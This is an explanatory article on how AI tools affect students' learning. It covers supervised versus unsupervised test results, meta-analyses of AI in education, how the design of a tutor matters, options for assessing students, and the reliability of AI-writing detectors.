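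The team then looked at a placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone. Supervised students did not speed up on word problems relative to graph problems, so students had probably not just become quicker at them. The supervised students' odds of solving a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, which would reduce a success rate of 70 per cent to about 64. The odds rose by 85 per cent among unsupervised students.

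This is the best evidence here about ordinary study, but nobody observed the students using AI. The learning times and the test answers come from separate sets of data, so the study can't show that the students who hurried were the ones who later got answers wrong. The fall in supervised results is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 44 per cent. Still, it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would make the same kind of problem harder under supervision and easier without it.

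### What the pooled studies show

Researchers have pooled hundreds of studies of AI and learning, with mixed success. The most popular of these analyses claimed large benefits from ChatGPT. According to Government Technology, the journal retracted it in April 2026 over "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", after readers had opened it 492,000 times and other papers had cited it 270 times. Within days of its publication, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* had reanalysed the data to account for journals being more likely to publish positive results, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

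*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, applies a similar correction to 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. The correction reduces the average benefit by about two thirds, to 0.20 standard deviations, with an interval that begins at zero. Contractor and Reyes get almost the same average, 0.19, from 14 other experiments that tested people without AI. A gain of that size would move an average student past seven or eight others in a year group of 100. But Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could range from very harmful to enormously beneficial, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular classroom.

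The results for maths look better. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), an analysis updated every two months, covered 37 studies in November, with an average benefit of 0.52. The average was 0.35 in trials that assigned individual students at random, which are usually more trustworthy. Only three of the 37 studies included a delayed test, so most can't show whether the learning lasted.

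Strohmaier and colleagues found a benefit of 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 when it replaced one, though only four studies tested replacement. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* (2025) found a larger contrast, 1.43 with a teacher's support and 0.08 without. The 1.43 figure is about five times the average benefit of structured human tutoring, which Contractor and Reyes put at 0.29, so it is probably due more to weak studies than to excellent teaching. Both analyses also compare different studies, which may have differed in more than the teacher's role.

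Some specialists think the pooled figures mean very little. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, argue that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains to ChatGPT, because many studies describe the teaching vaguely or compare it with something unsuitable. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examined the studies behind two large meta-analyses and found that only 12 per cent used standardised achievement tests. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI can help students learn if they still do the thinking themselves, but that many don't when they are unsupervised.

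### Why the design of the tool matters

Experiments that randomly steer students towards different uses of the same AI avoid the problem of students choosing how to use it themselves. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four of them, students who had to do more of the work did better later, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. (GPT Tutor's advantage over GPT Base was 0.18.) In another, students learned no more from a tutor that gave step-by-step support than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the last, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam scores. Hints are therefore a good default, but they may not improve learning in every case.

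Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model. Writing a good essay used to require reading and thinking, so even a student who cared only about the grade had a reason to learn. If AI writes the essay, knowing the subject no longer improves the grade, so the student has less reason to read as well as to write.

A hint-only tutor can also do better than a teacher in some settings. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial led by Kestin in undergraduate physics, in which a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than well-taught classes. But a university that provides such a tutor can't stop students from using an ordinary chatbot as well.

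It probably also matters whether students try a task before they see the machine's answer. A pupil who has attempted a paragraph can compare it with the chatbot's version and notice what is missing. After reading a finished answer, pupils can no longer find out what they would have written. There is little direct evidence for this. In the brain study, students who wrote alone first and then used ChatGPT had better recall and more activity in some brain regions. Kosmyna suggested from this that timing might be important, but the result again comes from the 18 people who switched. Everett and colleagues' trial of having clinicians give an opinion first measured their diagnoses, not what they learned.

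### Four ways to assess students

A finished essay no longer shows what its author can do, so schools have to assess something else. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* recommended supervised exams for factual knowledge and suggested that teachers design unsupervised assignments on the assumption that students will use AI. The ALEKS figures support this advice, because unsupervised results improved while supervised ones got worse.

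The table compares four options for a class of 30. The times are rough assumptions and leave out ordinary marking.

| Assessment | What it measures | Extra cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | What a student can write alone, in limited time | One hour of class time | It favours fast writers and leaves no time for research or redrafting. |
| Oral defence of an essay | Whether the student understands the essay | 5 hours, at 10 minutes each | Nervous students do badly, and a student can study an essay that a machine wrote. |
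| Records of drafting | How the text developed | 1 hour 30 minutes, at 3 minutes each | A student can retype a machine's text with pauses and false starts. |
| Correcting a machine's text | Whether the student can find and fix errors | About 1 hour to prepare the text | At home, a student can ask another model to find the errors. |

Supervised writing is the hardest to cheat on, but some students in Contractor and Reyes's laboratory broke the rules even with staff watching. Supervised writing is also a poor test of the skills needed for a long project, which depends on finding sources and changing one's mind.

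An oral defence can cover a long project. A student who has studied a machine-written essay well enough to answer unexpected questions has at least learned something. A school can save time by choosing students at random. If a teacher questions six of the 30 students after each assignment, the defences take an hour. A student who has a machine write all five assignments in a year then has a 67 per cent chance of facing at least one defence (1 − 0.8⁵). That may be enough to discourage cheating, but most essays are never defended, so the defence shouldn't be the only evidence for a grade.

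Records of drafting are more useful for teaching than for catching students who submit machine-written work. A teacher who sees that a student wrote her conclusion first and never revised it can give her useful advice. But the record covers only what happened in one document, so it can't show whether she was copying text from her phone.

Correcting a machine's text is the closest of the four to the job Ben may eventually do. In *The Revolution Has Arrived*, Beale (2025) describes an exercise in which students debate with a chatbot and the teacher marks the transcript, including how well they correct the chatbot when it is wrong. This could be interesting, but every student would meet different errors. Giving them all the same text with deliberate errors is fairer and quicker to mark.

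The mark should also count good sentences that the student spoils. Otherwise, a student could get full marks by crossing out everything. Suppose the text makes 20 claims about the causes of a war, and five are false. Amira corrects three and leaves the rest alone, so her version has two false claims. Chloe corrects four but makes six true claims false, so hers has seven, more than the original. The teacher should also leave out an important cause to see who notices.

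Most courses could sensibly combine supervised writing for the grades that matter, oral defences of a few randomly chosen longer projects, and regular correction exercises in class. Homework could then be practice, and students who let a machine do it would mainly harm their own results.

### What an AI detector can show

Some schools would prefer to keep the old assignments and use software to detect machine-written submissions. This software estimates how closely a text resembles what language models write, which is evidence about who wrote it but not about whether it is true.

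Contractor and Reyes ran their students' essays through a recent commercial detector, Pangram 4. It flagged 86 per cent of the text from students who had AI write for them, 57 per cent from those who used AI both to write and to explain, and 21 per cent from those who used it mainly for explanations. Many teachers would allow that last use, so a flag doesn't distinguish well between cheating and permitted help.

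Pangram flagged 6.6 per cent of the text from the group that wasn't allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes suggest that this includes some secret use of AI as well as false alarms, so the false-alarm rate for these students was at most 6.6 per cent and could be much lower. Because the figure is a share of text, it could come from a few essays that Pangram flagged completely or from a sentence or two in most of them, and a school would need to know which before accusing anyone.

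The chance that a flagged student cheated depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a school checks 2,000 essays with a detector that flags 86 per cent of machine-written essays. The table shows the results if the detector also flags 7 per cent of essays that students wrote themselves, which is close to the upper limit above, or 1 per cent.

| Essays written by a machine | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged essay is machine-written |
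|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (20%) | 7% | 344 | 112 | 75% |
| 100 (5%) | 7% | 86 | 133 | 39% |
| 400 (20%) | 1% | 344 | 16 | 96% |
| 100 (5%) | 1% | 86 | 19 | 82% |

In the second row, most of the flagged students are innocent. If the detector flags Amira's essay, the chance that a machine wrote it is 39 per cent, and it should be lower if her teacher has seen her write equally well in class. Even in the best case, 16 honest students would have to defend themselves. As with a judge model, running the same detector again would add almost no new evidence.

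Schools don't know how many essays a machine wrote. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which 20 to 34 per cent of college students admitted to using AI to cheat, but it is unclear whether they did so once or every week. If an essay is flagged as machine-written, it is reasonable to have a short conversation with the student about it, which any student who wrote the essay should be able to manage, but the flag isn't enough to justify punishment.

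### Should students write alone or learn to direct?

Teachers who want to protect unaided writing argue that students find out what they think by writing, and that nobody can judge a text without having struggled to produce one. Others argue that schools should teach students to direct and check AI, because many of them will work that way. Beale expects conversation with language models to become the normal way of using technology. In 2023, Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues argued in *ChatGPT for good?* that teachers could use chatbots' biases and need for oversight to teach students about the risks of AI.

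The two sides disagree most about whether students can learn to check without first learning to write. Students can clearly learn parts of the verification procedure this way. A pupil who can't write a good history essay can still look up a reference, compare a quotation with its source and add up a column of figures. Schools should probably teach these habits early. But the procedure begins with a list of what the text must contain, and a pupil who knows nothing about the causes of the war can't write that list and will struggle to notice a weak argument in which every sentence is true.

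People can learn a subject without writing essays, by reading, discussing it and solving problems. The students in Contractor and Reyes's trial learned slightly more when they spent less time writing. However, most of the AI users in that trial still wrote their own essays and used AI for explanations, so their results aren't evidence that students can learn by directing a machine from the beginning.

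The most relevant evidence comes from workplaces rather than schools. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better work on their own after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. The senior lawyers presumably knew enough to see why a draft was good or bad and to learn from it. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. Both results suggest that people get more from directing AI once they know the work.

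That supports teaching the two skills in order within each subject, not banning AI until students leave school. Pupils could write their first few history essays in class without AI, then correct an AI's essay on a topic they have already covered, and then direct an AI in writing an essay on a new topic. They would repeat this sequence for each unfamiliar kind of work, so a good essay writer who had never written a laboratory report would first write one without AI.

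The trials described here measured answers, grades and essays, not whether students who learned this way catch more errors. A school could begin to test this with two similar classes. One class would spend a term writing its own essays and the other directing AI, and then both would correct the same machine-written text under supervision.
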